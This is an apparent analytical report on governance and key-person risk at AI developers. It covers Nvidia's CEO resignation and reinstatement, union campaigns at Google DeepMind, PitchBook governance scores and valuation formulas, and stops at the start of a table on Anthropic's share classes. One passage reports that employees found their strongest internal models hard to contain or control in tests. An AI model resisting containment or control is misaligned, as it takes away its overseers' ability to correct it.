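Nvidia designs the processors on which most AI models run. Jensen Huang co-founded it and had led it for 33 years. On 8 November 2026 its board said it had opened an investigation after reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. News coverage concerned an affair with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspected of spying for China, a suspicion that Huang disputes, according to PBS News. The board accepted his resignation on 11 November and announced it the next day.

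Nvidia's shares fell as much as 14% when trading opened on 12 November but closed only 4.3% lower, at $166.19 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade*, 2026). The S&P 500 lost 0.35% that day and an index of chip companies lost 0.5% (AsiaOne, *Wall Street ends lower as Nvidia CEO resigns; US yields up*, 2026). If Nvidia's shares normally move one for one with the market, their abnormal return was about −4%.

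Shares in Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and Broadcom, which compete with Nvidia in AI processors, each rose by more than 5%. These gains suggest that investors expected Nvidia to lose business to competitors, and they are harder to explain by general worry about AI. The research firm Bernstein reacted far more strongly than the market and halved its price target for Nvidia, according to Almazora (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as shares tumble on succession fears*.

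Part of the loss had come earlier. Nvidia shares fell 12.75% over the five trading days to 13 November, while the S&P 500 gained 2.5% (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise*, 2026). Besides the investigation, *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022* (Ehsan, 2026) lists a high inflation figure and a report that billions of dollars' worth of chips had reached China among that week's bad news.

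On 17 November Nvidia published record results and its board ruled out Huang's return (Duffy and Towfighi, 2026, *Nvidia board rules out Jensen Huang’s return as CEO during earnings call*). On 20 November the shares lost another 14% and closed at $125.53. Reuters had reported that day that the US securities regulator was examining possible accounting issues at Nvidia (Ma, 2026, *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*). The whole sector was also falling, with the chip index down about 10.7% and AMD down 13.25% (Huxiu, 2026, *美股崩了，英伟达暴跌超14%*).

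The board then changed its mind and reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November, after pressure from President Trump, Elon Musk, investors and a petition with 206,000 signatures, according to Almazora (2026), in *Back by popular demand*. Nvidia's shares rose 31.5%. The table compares the three days:

| Date | News about Nvidia | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Chip index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Huang's resignation announced | −4.3% | −0.35% | −0.5% |
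| 20 November | Accounting inquiry reported | −14.0% | −3.7% | −10.7% |
| 23 November | Huang reinstated | +31.5% | +4.7% | +14% |

On the day of the return, Nvidia beat the S&P 500 by about 27 percentage points and the chip index by about 17. The gap with the chip index was worth more than $500 billion at Friday's price. On 12 November, Nvidia's loss relative to the same index was roughly $160 billion. If both days' moves reflected Huang's value to the company, the two amounts should be similar.

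By 12 November investors had known about the investigation for days, and some of them probably hoped that Huang would come back or that the board would find a strong successor. His return was much more of a surprise, because the board had refused it less than a week before. It also settled a political question. Associated Press' *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026) reported Trump's statement that the administration had assured Nvidia there were no national security concerns. That assurance was valuable in itself to a company whose exports the government controls. Share futures were already pointing to a rise before the announcement, so part of the gain was probably a rebound from the previous week.

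Subtracting the market's return here removes some of the effect being measured, because Huang's reinstatement also raised the index. The Nasdaq-100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, gained more than $2 trillion on 23 November, according to The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Nvidia accounted for nearly $1 trillion of that, based on the figure in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). The reinstatement also lifted companies that buy Nvidia's chips or build data centres.

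Over the whole episode, from the close on 11 November to the close on 23 November, Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 both fell about 5%, though by 20 November Nvidia had been about 18 percentage points behind the index. This is what one would expect if Huang's absence was costing shareholders a lot and his return undid most of the damage, but the regulator's inquiry and the sector's slump make the size of the cost uncertain.

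Nvidia is good evidence that a single leader can matter to the share price of a very large company, even though Jenter and colleagues found that sudden deaths of chief executives at large companies led to small gains on average. It is weaker evidence about AI laboratories, because Huang's dealings with governments on chip exports were part of his value to Nvidia, and a laboratory depends more on its researchers than a company with record sales of an existing product does.

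### Why prices can stay calm

A developer's value can fall sharply without any visible change in price. For a private company, the simplest reason is that nobody trades its shares that day. OpenAI's valuation roughly tripled between April and October 2023, or about 20% a month if growth was steady. At that pace, one month's growth would more than offset a 15% loss, and the next deal would still be at a higher price than the last.

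Private prices also come only from completed deals. If investors are alarmed enough to abandon a funding round, it produces no lower price, and the press keeps citing the last valuation. Investors who go ahead can accept a high headline price and protect themselves in the terms, for instance with a right to get their money back before other shareholders receive anything. Outsiders who see only the headline price would not know that the terms had changed.

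A large listed company's other businesses dilute the effect of an AI leadership crisis on its share price. Microsoft was worth about $2.8 trillion in November 2023, during OpenAI's leadership crisis. Its reported 49% interest in OpenAI's profits was worth about $42 billion at OpenAI's $86 billion valuation, or 1.5% of Microsoft's value. If the crisis had permanently halved OpenAI's value, the direct loss would have been 0.75% of Microsoft's value. Microsoft's share price often moved by more than that on an ordinary day.

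Investors may also expect the decision to be reversed, in which case the shares fall by less than they would for a permanent departure. If investors had given Altman an even chance of returning, Microsoft's direct loss would have shrunk again, to less than 0.4%. A small fall alone therefore doesn't show whether shareholders think a leader is replaceable or think he is indispensable but will soon be back. The OpenAI crisis also began just before a weekend, so investors already knew about Microsoft's job offer when the market reopened on Monday.

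Other news also affects share prices at the same time, as it did for Alphabet in June 2026 and for Nvidia throughout November. Anthropic will be easier to study than the private developers because its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (Associated Press, *Wall Street continues on losing streak as Dow drops 1,100 points*, 2026), but estimating a share's normal relationship with the market usually takes months of daily prices. Anthropic fell 8.5% on its second day of trading, when the rest of the sector also fell. If a senior researcher had resigned that morning, the effect on the price would have been very hard to detect.

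## Organised staff action at AI developers

OpenAI's employees won Sam Altman's reinstatement as chief executive within days of signing a letter in November 2023, helped by Microsoft's offer to hire them all. Staff at AI developers have since tried slower methods, including a legal claim for union recognition in London. Most of their demands concern how customers may use the models, and these staff have won much less.

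### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

In 2018, after staff protests, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It removed the pledge from its website in February 2025. In late April 2026 it agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

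Days later, DeepMind employees who belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted on whether to seek recognition, which would require managers to negotiate with the union as the representative of a whole group of staff. The union said 98% were in favour. Only members voted, so the result is weak evidence of what the rest of the London office thinks. The staff wanted Google to end US and Israeli military use of its AI, restore the 2018 pledge, set up an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse a project on moral grounds.

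Google turned down voluntary union recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, a public mediation service, according to the Communication Workers Union (CWU)'s *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The talks produced no agreement, and on 12 November the CWU and a second union, Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the tribunal that handles recognition disputes in Great Britain. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED, quotes a CWU officer complaining that managers had treated the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had listened to supporters and opponents of a union and had "acted in good faith from the outset".

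Reports differ on how many people the union would represent. Bot Mutiny gives roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a newsletter article sympathetic to the campaign, gives 1,200 and treats that as the whole London office. The figures may differ because the application leaves some jobs out. The committee should know the exact number, because the employer must send it a list of everyone in the proposed group within five working days.

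On 1 December Steinhorn still described the vote as upcoming and gave no date.

### What a ballot would decide

The official guide *Statutory Recognition* sets out the Central Arbitration Committee's procedure. A panel of three first decides whether to accept the union's application. At least 10% of the proposed group must belong to the union. Unions also used to have to show that most of the group was likely to support them, but Parliament dropped that test from 6 April 2026 (*New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*, 2026). Panels accept most applications at this stage, according to the committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026).

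Google and the unions then have 20 working days to agree which jobs belong in the group, and if they can't, the panel decides. If more than half the group already belongs to the union, the panel will normally declare the union recognised without a vote. Otherwise an independent body runs a secret ballot, and the union needs a majority of the votes cast. Before April it also needed support from 40% of the whole group. In a group of 1,000 where only 300 people vote, 151 votes are now enough, whereas the union previously needed at least 400.

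If every stage took its standard time, the ballot would take place around late February 2027, though the panel can extend most of the deadlines. If the campaign lost, the same unions could not apply again for substantially the same group for three years.

Winning recognition would not give staff the right to refuse a project, because it obliges an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to include other subjects. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind makes this argument to its staff, and the official guide supports it. To get a right of refusal or an end to military contracts, the unions would have to persuade Google or put pressure on it in other ways.

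A strike is the most obvious form of staff action. In May the CWU said its campaign would include "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as Gemini. None had been reported by early December. Since February 2026 a strike vote has been valid for 12 months, and unions must give employers 10 days' notice, according to the TUC, the federation of British trade unions. In 10 days a customer could postpone a launch or move some simple work elsewhere, but few could replace a model built into their own products.

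If Google granted staff a right to refuse projects, the effect on its business would depend on who used it. Managers could probably find others to do the work if 50 people out of 1,000 declined a defence project, but the customer might wait months if the only five people who knew how to adapt Gemini to a classified network declined. An investor would have to assess reliance on so few people as a form of key-person dependence.

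A new UK law giving unions a right to enter workplaces led Google to agree in November to let a different union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

### Letters and petitions

Google's staff usually cite Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, as a precedent. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition against it, several resigned, and Google gave up the contract. This is a clear case of a customer losing its supplier because of staff action.

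Letters in 2026 achieved less. In February, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to allow every lawful use of its models, several hundred Google employees and a smaller group at OpenAI signed a joint letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their companies to refuse uses such as domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within days. After wider public criticism, it added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. The signatories, customers and the press may all have had some influence on that change.

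More than 600 Google employees signed another open letter against Google's own Pentagon deal that spring. Google kept the deal. A spokeswoman said the company was proud to support national security, and that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight".

Current and former employees told Nolan that cost-cutting and layoffs across the industry had weakened their bargaining power since 2018. Protest has also become riskier. The Next Web reported that in 2024 Google fired 28 employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with the Israeli government. Staff probably have less leverage, too, when the customer has other willing suppliers. If Google's staff forced it to withdraw from its Pentagon agreement, Google would lose revenue, but the Pentagon could buy from OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft or Amazon,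 which have all signed similar agreements.

A larger petition at Google sought protections against layoffs. In July 2026 the Alphabet Workers Union delivered more than 4,500 signatures to the office of the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections*. The signatories wanted guaranteed severance pay, voluntary buyouts before any compulsory layoffs, and the option to take severance as extended paid leave. The union also wanted Google to end performance ratings that workers say follow quotas. Google denies using quotas.

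The union says Google has offered voluntary exit packages to more than 70,000 workers since the campaign began. Google did not immediately comment. It may have made the offers because it wanted fewer employees, but if the campaign caused them, it had far more effect than any letter about military use.

### The security officers' strike vote

On 2 September 2026, about 14,000 security officers in California authorised a strike over alleged unfair labour practices. They guard offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Salesforce but work for contractors such as Allied Universal and Securitas, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). They had been negotiating for about five months for higher wages, better healthcare and more training, and made no demands about AI. The vote did not set a strike date.

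The dispute had already affected Anthropic the previous week, when Allied Universal warned of a strike and Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work from home for two days. The union said it had neither authorised nor threatened a strike on those days. For an investor this is a supplier risk, because the developer's managers are not party to the dispute and can't settle it. Guards also matter more to these companies than to most, after an attacker reportedly threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in April.

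### Fears about releasing the strongest models

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found these models, which were far more powerful than their public ones, hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

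OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make the model safe.

Axios reported what employees think. They had not organised a petition or threatened to resign together, and it is hard to tell what share of the workforce Axios meant by "many". Their worry may still matter more to shareholders than the petitions do, because it concerns the next product and neither company dismissed it.

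By a rough calculation using the 12% required return in Rolfes's valuation, delaying all of Anthropic's future cash flow by three months would cut the company's value by about 2.8%, or $27 billion at the June valuation. Delaying a single model by three months could cost less, since customers would keep paying for the existing models, or more if a competitor released a better one in the meantime. It could also increase the company's value if it prevented a serious accident.

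### Effects on products, customers and prices

No published evidence links any of these actions to an interrupted customer service or a change in a share price. Effects on policy and products are also small:

| Action in 2026 | Change in policy or practice | Delay to a product |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind union campaign | Talks with managers; military contracts unchanged | None found |
| Letters on military use | Google's deal unchanged; possible influence on the wording of OpenAI's | None found |
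| Google layoff petition | Voluntary exit offers, which the union credits to its campaign | None found |
| Security officers' dispute | Two days of remote work at Anthropic | None found |
| Staff fears about strong models | Both companies say they may slow down | Possible, but neither company named a product |

The lack of a price reaction is weak evidence that investors are unconcerned. Going by Lee and Mas's average, a union win at DeepMind would cost Alphabet's shareholders about $40 million. Alphabet was worth $4.3 trillion in July, so the loss would be about 0.001% of its value, too small to detect in the share price. OpenAI has no listed shares, and Anthropic's had traded for only three days when Axios published its report. Some customers may also have reacted privately, for example by asking for a shorter contract.

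### Does staff pressure raise or lower risk?

Employees often see problems before investors or customers can. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind researcher who supported the union, resigned because she believed the company's military contracts did not require enough human oversight of automated decisions to kill. She also made public a clause in DeepMind's employment contract that barred researchers for life from criticising the company. Shareholders and customers had reason to want to know about the clause, since it limited what they could learn from former researchers. Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to amend it.

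Early objections from staff can also save shareholders money. Suppose they lead a developer to add a human check to a military system, at a cost of $50 million. If the check lowers the chance of a $5 billion loss by 5 percentage points, it saves $250 million on average, so shareholders are better off even though the staff delayed the project. A union could let staff raise such objections more regularly and with less disruption than a sudden mass resignation.

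But the same employees could interrupt the service. Liguori argues that Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance and that their developers can't risk strikes. DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, and people Steinhorn interviewed said that training newcomers is difficult when the technology changes so fast. Liguori and the others support the union and have a reason to emphasise its power, but a customer should take the possibility of disruption seriously. Its right to compensation would depend on how its contract treats strikes. The danger is greater for a military customer, because ending its access is one of the campaign's aims.

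So far, the threat that staff action poses to continuity is mostly hypothetical. The only disruption to a developer's routine in 2026 came from a dispute between guards and their own employers, and it lasted two days. There is slightly more evidence that staff action can provide early warnings, from DeepMind's review of its contracts, but nobody has yet shown that staff pressure prevented a loss. A long-term shareholder has more to gain from early warnings than a customer on a one-year contract, who may bear the disruption and leave before any benefit arrives.

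Investors and customers could be misled by counting public disputes. DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism discouraged researchers from speaking up whether or not they had seen anything wrong, so a developer with few public complaints may just have stricter contracts.

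## How analysts score and value governance

Staff campaigns have had little visible effect on share prices, and boardroom disputes are rare, so investors who want to account for either have to rely heavily on judgement, which research analysts sell. The data company PitchBook publishes governance scores for five AI companies. Its analyst Harrison Rolfes has also estimated what Anthropic and OpenAI are worth, but the scores have little influence on those estimates.

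### PitchBook's AI Business Quality score

Rolfes (2026), in *Ranking the AI Giants*, introduced the AI Business Quality score in March for investors who buy stakes in private AI companies. It covers Databricks, which mainly sells data software, but leaves out Google because nobody can buy a stake in Google's AI work alone. Rolfes marks each company from 1 to 10 on five dimensions and takes a weighted average:

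score = (0.20 × capital efficiency) + (0.25 × revenue quality) + (0.15 × computing independence) + (0.20 × governance optionality) + (0.20 × moat durability)

Capital efficiency compares yearly revenue with the capital a company has raised. Revenue quality depends on how reliably customers stay and spend more. Computing independence depends on how much control the company has over its own processors. Moat durability is how long the company's competitive advantages should last.

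Governance optionality is a company's ability to carry out large transactions, such as listing its shares, merging or raising money. Rolfes judges it by the complexity of the corporate structure, the board's make-up, key-person risk and the company's position with regulators, but does not name staff action as a criterion. A score of 10 means a clean structure and readiness to list immediately, while a 1 means "structural impediments or single-person control".

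A company can therefore score well because it could sell shares tomorrow, even if its leaders are close to a damaging quarrel. The March scores were:

| Company | Governance | Overall score | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks | 9 | 8.7 | $134 billion |
| Anthropic | 7 | 7.4 | $380 billion |
| xAI | 5 | 5.4 | $250 billion |
| Safe Superintelligence | 5 | 2.3 | $32 billion |
| OpenAI | 4 | 4.8 | $840 billion |

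Safe Superintelligence's 5 is the oddest of these. Rolfes attributes it to a clean corporate structure, but recognises when discussing the price that the company's value depended largely on Ilya Sutskever. Google bought DeepMind for an estimated $650 million in 2014, before DeepMind had any revenue. Safe Superintelligence's valuation was 49 times as high, which Rolfes takes to mean either that investors think Sutskever is worth 49 times what DeepMind's Demis Hassabis was, or that AI talent has become 49 times as valuable. Governance supplies 1.0 of Safe Superintelligence's 2.3 points, even though a company so dependent on one person would be expected to score near the bottom for key-person risk.

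xAI also scored 5, although Rolfes cites Elon Musk's sole control of it, which the published scale equates with a 1. Rolfes defines only the two ends of the scale, so another analyst could defend a much lower number.

Key people can affect other dimensions too. Databricks' head of AI, Naveen Rao, left in September 2025, and the company had not publicly named a successor. Rolfes lists this as a concern under moat durability, where Databricks scored 8.

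Rolfes tested the ranking with three other sets of weights, all of which kept governance at 20%. Doubling that to 40% and shrinking the other weights in proportion would not change the ranking. Safe Superintelligence, the company that depends most on one person, would gain about 0.7 points, and no other company would move by more than 0.2.

The scores also explain little of what investors pay. OpenAI had the lowest governance score and the highest valuation. Rolfes describes the relationship between overall score and valuation as inverse, but the correlation across all five companies is almost zero. It is clearly negative only if Safe Superintelligence is excluded, and five companies are too few to establish whether there is a relationship.

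The scores are most closely linked to investment decisions through maximum holdings, which range from 8% for Databricks to 2% for OpenAI and less than 1% for Safe Superintelligence. These limits follow the order of the overall scores, so a low governance score could lead an investor to buy less of a company without changing the estimate of its value.

### Anthropic's score and its estimated value

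By June 2026 Anthropic's overall score had risen to 8.2. Rolfes gave it 6.5 for capital efficiency, 9.2 for revenue quality, 8.0 for computing independence, 8.0 for governance and 9.0 for moat durability:

(0.20 × 6.5) + (0.25 × 9.2) + (0.15 × 8.0) + (0.20 × 8.0) + (0.20 × 9.0) = 8.2

For governance, Rolfes credited Anthropic with a simpler structure than OpenAI's and did not mention the federal dispute that had lowered the score in March. Rolfes expected the governance score to fall between 5.5 and 8.5 after the prospectus, the widest range of the five dimensions. At 5.5, governance would contribute 1.1 points instead of 1.6, lowering the overall score to 7.7. Anthropic would remain far ahead of OpenAI, which still scored 4.8.

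That half point has no standard dollar value. Rolfes divides each company's valuation by its score, which gives $117.7 billion a point for Anthropic, $177.5 billion for OpenAI and $13.9 billion for Safe Superintelligence. At Anthropic's ratio, half a point would be worth about $59 billion. Rolfes uses the ratio to argue that some companies are overpriced.

Rolfes values Anthropic separately, from its free cash flow, which is the cash left after running costs, taxes and investment. The three scenarios differ in revenue and in margins, including the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service:

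| Scenario | Gross margin | Revenue in 2030 | Free cash flow in 2030 | Estimated value in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | Below 35% | $150–200 billion | $25–40 billion | $180–290 billion |
| Base | 40–50% | $250–350 billion | $75–120 billion | $550–875 billion |
| Bull | 55% or more | $400–500 billion | $160–225 billion | $1,150–1,650 billion |

With Rolfes's 12% required return and 3% long-run growth, a short formula reproduces these values closely:

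value = free cash flow in 2030 × 1.03 ÷ (0.12 − 0.03) ÷ 1.12⁴

At the top of the base case, $120 billion of free cash flow makes the company worth about $1,373 billion in 2030. Discounting that by four years at 12% gives $873 billion.

This calculation has no governance term, so cutting the governance score from 8.0 to 5.5 would not change any of the three estimates. A dispute could be one reason for weak revenue in the bear case, but Rolfes gives it neither a probability nor a cost.

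The required return doesn't seem to reflect governance either. A week earlier, Rolfes (2026) used a 10% return and the same 3% growth for OpenAI in *An Eye on OpenAI*, although OpenAI's governance score was half of Anthropic's. If the return included a premium for governance risk, OpenAI's should have been higher than Anthropic's. At 12%, OpenAI would need roughly 40% more free cash flow in 2030 to justify its $852 billion valuation.

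Some governance problems would be easy to value if companies disclosed more. Rolfes gives OpenAI a score of 4 partly because its nonprofit foundation holds an undisclosed number of warrants, which are rights to buy new shares at a set price. If the foundation bought five new shares for every 100 existing ones for almost nothing, each existing share's claim on the company would shrink by about 4.8%.

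The other reasons are harder to quantify. Rolfes lists the November 2023 board crisis, a congressional inquiry into Sam Altman, and the fact that Altman is the only executive on both the company's and the foundation's boards and has no disclosed shares. Rolfes rates OpenAI underweight, which means recommending that investors hold less of it than a typical portfolio would. None of the four changes that could raise the rating to neutral concerns these problems. A further upgrade to overweight would require, among other things, that any grant of shares to Altman depend on profit margins.

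### The disagreement between OpenAI's leaders

In April 2026, news reports described friction between Altman and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, over whether the company could pay for its future computing contracts if growth did not pick up. On 27 April the two issued a joint statement calling the reports "ridiculous". In a note published the next day, *OpenAI*, Rolfes (2026) argued that this denial was more informative than the company's missed revenue targets. Rolfes reasoned that healthy companies preparing to list don't need to announce that their leaders agree about spending, and that a report executives feel compelled to deny in such terms is "usually close to accurate".

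Rolfes offers no data for that rule. A denial is evidence of friction only if executives deny true reports more often than false ones. Suppose a reader gives a report a 50% chance of being true and expects executives to deny 80% of true reports and 60% of false ones. A denial then raises that chance only to 57%. Executives who hope to sell shares soon have a strong incentive to deny a false report quickly, so the real difference between the two denial rates may be smaller.

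The scores in the April note also differ from those in the March report. In April Rolfes wrote that OpenAI's governance had scored 3 in March, and cited an overall score of 4.2. The March report gives 4 for governance and 4.8 overall. Changing only the governance score to 3 lowers the overall score to 4.6, which explains only part of the difference. The March report also lists OpenAI's capital efficiency as 4 in one table and 3 in another, but the April note uses 4. In June Rolfes again gave 4 for governance and 4.8 overall. An investor who compared the April and June notes would see OpenAI's overall score rise by 0.6 points, but the rise may only reflect an inconsistency in PitchBook's records.

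Rolfes warned in April that the overall score might fall to the high threes, but it didn't. The reasons given in June for the governance score did not include the disagreement with Friar.

Better evidence that the two leaders disagreed came in July. Rolfes (2026), in another note titled *OpenAI*, reported that Friar had favoured a 2027 listing since October 2025, because of the company's spending commitments and the burden of reporting as a public company. Altman had been planning to list in September 2026. In late June, reports emerged that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting, and shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell as much as 13% in Tokyo.

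That fall is evidence of what a delay cost one shareholder, but it is a poor measure of what the disagreement cost. Rolfes attributed the delay mainly to price. Advisers had reportedly told OpenAI's managers that the company could list in 2026 at a valuation below $1 trillion or wait until 2027 to justify the full figure. When Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in September, he cited safety and alignment instead.

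The disagreement may not have been a reason to mark OpenAI down. Rolfes thought Friar was "asking the right question" about the computing contracts. A finance chief who challenges the chief executive over spending may be protecting shareholders, and an analyst who marks a company down for every reported argument will end up favouring companies where people are afraid to disagree. Whether the chief executive can ignore the challenge matters more to investors. By July, OpenAI's overall score had slipped to 4.53, and Rolfes attributed its gap with Anthropic to how little revenue OpenAI earned from its users and its capital.

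### Adding governance to a valuation

An analyst could include these risks with one extra term. Let *h* be the yearly chance of a damaging event, such as a founder's departure or a fight over control, and let *L* be the share of the company's value that the event would destroy. With *r* as the required return and *g* as long-run growth:

value ≈ next year's cash flow ÷ (r + hL − g)

On average, the company loses *hL* of its value each year, which offsets part of its growth. With Rolfes's 12% return and 3% growth, a 4% chance each year of losing 25% of the value would make *hL* 1% and raise the divisor from 9% to 10%. The company would then be worth 10 times its cash flow instead of 11.1 times, a cut of 10%, or $96.5 billion at Anthropic's June valuation.

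Raising the required return to 13% would give the same answer for a different reason. The extra 1% here is an expected loss, so even an investor who holds many companies should include it in the price.

The 4% and the 25% are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on both:

| Yearly chance of the event | Price cut if it destroys 10% of value | If it destroys 25% | If it destroys 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
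| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| 4% | 4.3% | 10.0% | 18.2% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 21.7% | 35.7% |

For the loss of a chief executive alone, the evidence tends to support the lower figures. Aran, Broughman and Pollman found that about 7% of chief executives at venture-backed companies with unequal voting rights left each year. Nvidia's abnormal return was about −4% on the day it announced Jensen Huang's resignation. Together these give an *hL* of 0.28% and a price cut of 3%. Both are probably too low for an AI developer, because they leave out fights over control and the loss of whole research teams, and because Nvidia's investors had already priced in some of the damage.

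The formula also assumes that the event can happen again every year and that each loss is permanent. If it could happen only once, the same 4% annual chance of a 25% loss would cut the price by about 7.7%. If the company soon recovered, as OpenAI appears to have done after November 2023, the cut would be even smaller.

Timing has the opposite effect, because Rolfes's estimate of Anthropic's value comes entirely from cash flow after 2030, so an event in any of the next four years could reduce all of it. Adding the same 1% yearly loss to that calculation lowers the estimate by about 13%.

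Key-person and governance risks can also trigger each other. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run Anthropic until enough of them have left, after which the Long-Term Benefit Trust would take over. Several departures would then remove the company's leaders and change who controls it at the same time. An analyst who treated the two risks as independent would understate the chance of both happening together.

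### Other analysts

Other published research on Anthropic covers governance even less. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interview from before the filing, Rolfes named three hurdles for the company: securing enough computing power and energy, keeping customers' trust, and becoming so embedded in their work that they could hardly switch. Governance came up only as one of several safety-related disclosures to look for in the prospectus. Rolfes did not mention key people or staff action.

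In the interview, Rolfes advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models, but did not estimate the cost. This advice is relevant to the fear that Anthropic's trustees will put safety ahead of profit.

Morningstar's *Which of the 3 Giant AI IPOs Should You Buy?* repeats PitchBook's findings for a wider audience. It predicts that most investors will base their valuations on net revenue retention, a measure of how much existing customers spend compared with a year earlier. Morningstar owns PitchBook, so the two publications don't offer independent opinions.

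Other researchers chose similar subjects. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) focuses on revenue growth and the path to profit. MSCI's *Private Company Insights* covers Anthropic's business performance, its competitors and trading in its private shares.

This emphasis is reasonable up to a point. Rolfes's bear and bull cases differ by more than $850 billion, so an error about margins or revenue could easily outweigh a 10% adjustment for governance. But 10% of a company this size is close to $100 billion, and analysts can revise their estimates sharply once a risk becomes real, as Bernstein did with Nvidia.

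### Credit, governance and sustainability ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. When S&P rates a company, its analysts first assess the business and its finances, then adjust for other factors, including management and governance. Bad governance can make the rating lower than the company's finances would otherwise justify.

A lender can price the risk much as a shareholder does. Suppose a fight over control would raise a developer's yearly chance of default by 0.5 percentage points, and lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default. Lenders would then need about 0.3 percentage points of extra interest to break even, or $30 million a year on a $10 billion loan.

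Rolfes cites a $35 billion debt deal in June 2026, which paid for chips for Anthropic, as proof that private lenders will fund AI developers. The deal alone is weak evidence that lenders trust Anthropic's governance, because they may have been relying on the chips as security.

Firms such as ISS and MSCI sell investors governance ratings, mostly for listed companies. The criteria include board independence, executive pay, accounting and shareholder rights, and unequal voting rights generally lower a company's rating. PitchBook's score has a different purpose. Founders who can't be outvoted may find it easier to complete a merger or share sale, so the same voting structure could help a company make deals while lowering its rating for shareholder rights. An investor who saw a high score from one firm and a low score from another would need to check what each was measuring before concluding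 that they disagreed.

Sustainability ratings are an even less precise guide because they combine governance with environmental and social matters. A developer with weak shareholder rights could still get a respectable overall rating if its working conditions were good. An investor worried about a boardroom dispute would have to look at the governance component separately.

No public credit, governance or sustainability rating of Anthropic or OpenAI appears to measure these risks. Anthropic had been listed for little more than two weeks by early December, so such ratings may follow.

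### After Anthropic's filing

In June, Rolfes said PitchBook would recommend holding more Anthropic shares if the company disclosed clean status as a public benefit corporation, and fewer if it disclosed a share structure that concentrated votes in the founders' hands. The October prospectus appears to have met both conditions. Anthropic has that status, and its seven founders hold their majority of the votes through a single share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

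PitchBook published *Anthropic: What the S-1 Proves* on the day of the filing. The note's public summary describes an assessment of the company's finances, valuation and risks, but gives no new governance score. If founder control lowered the governance score to the bottom of Rolfes's range and the other June figures stayed the same, the overall score would still be 7.7. Morningstar's next commentary, *Anthropic’s IPO to Cast Long Shadow Over Private AI Stocks* (Davis, 2026), stressed the untested business model.

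*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and that they closed at $88.91 on 20 November. Buyers could read about the founders' votes before they paid, so the price presumably includes some allowance for those votes. The size of that allowance is unknown because Anthropic offered the public no shares with full control rights for comparison.

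## What prospectuses tell shareholders

Buyers of Anthropic's shares had 23 days to read about the founders' votes before they paid. The company published its filing on 26 October 2026 and set the price at $83 a share on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). US law determined much of what the filing disclosed.

### What US rules require

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the US securities regulator's rules on company disclosures, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares a speculative or risky investment. A fact is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must explain how each risk affects it and put generic risks, which could apply to any company, at the end. If the discussion runs to more than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages. Anthropic's summary lists 18 risks, according to *Anthropic files for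 Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

Item 101(c) requires a company to describe its workforce where this is material, including the number of employees and any measures or targets that managers use to run the business, such as targets for hiring and retention. Because the company chooses these measures, a developer may have to disclose that its managers track how many senior researchers leave each year, but it has no such measure to disclose if they don't.

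Neither rule requires a probability or an estimated loss. A developer can satisfy Item 105 by explaining that the loss of its chief scientist would delay its next model. It doesn't have to say whether the chance of losing the scientist is 2% or 40%, or whether the delay would cost $1 billion or $50 billion. Investors who want those numbers for a valuation have to estimate them.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

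Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of common stock:

| Class | Holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
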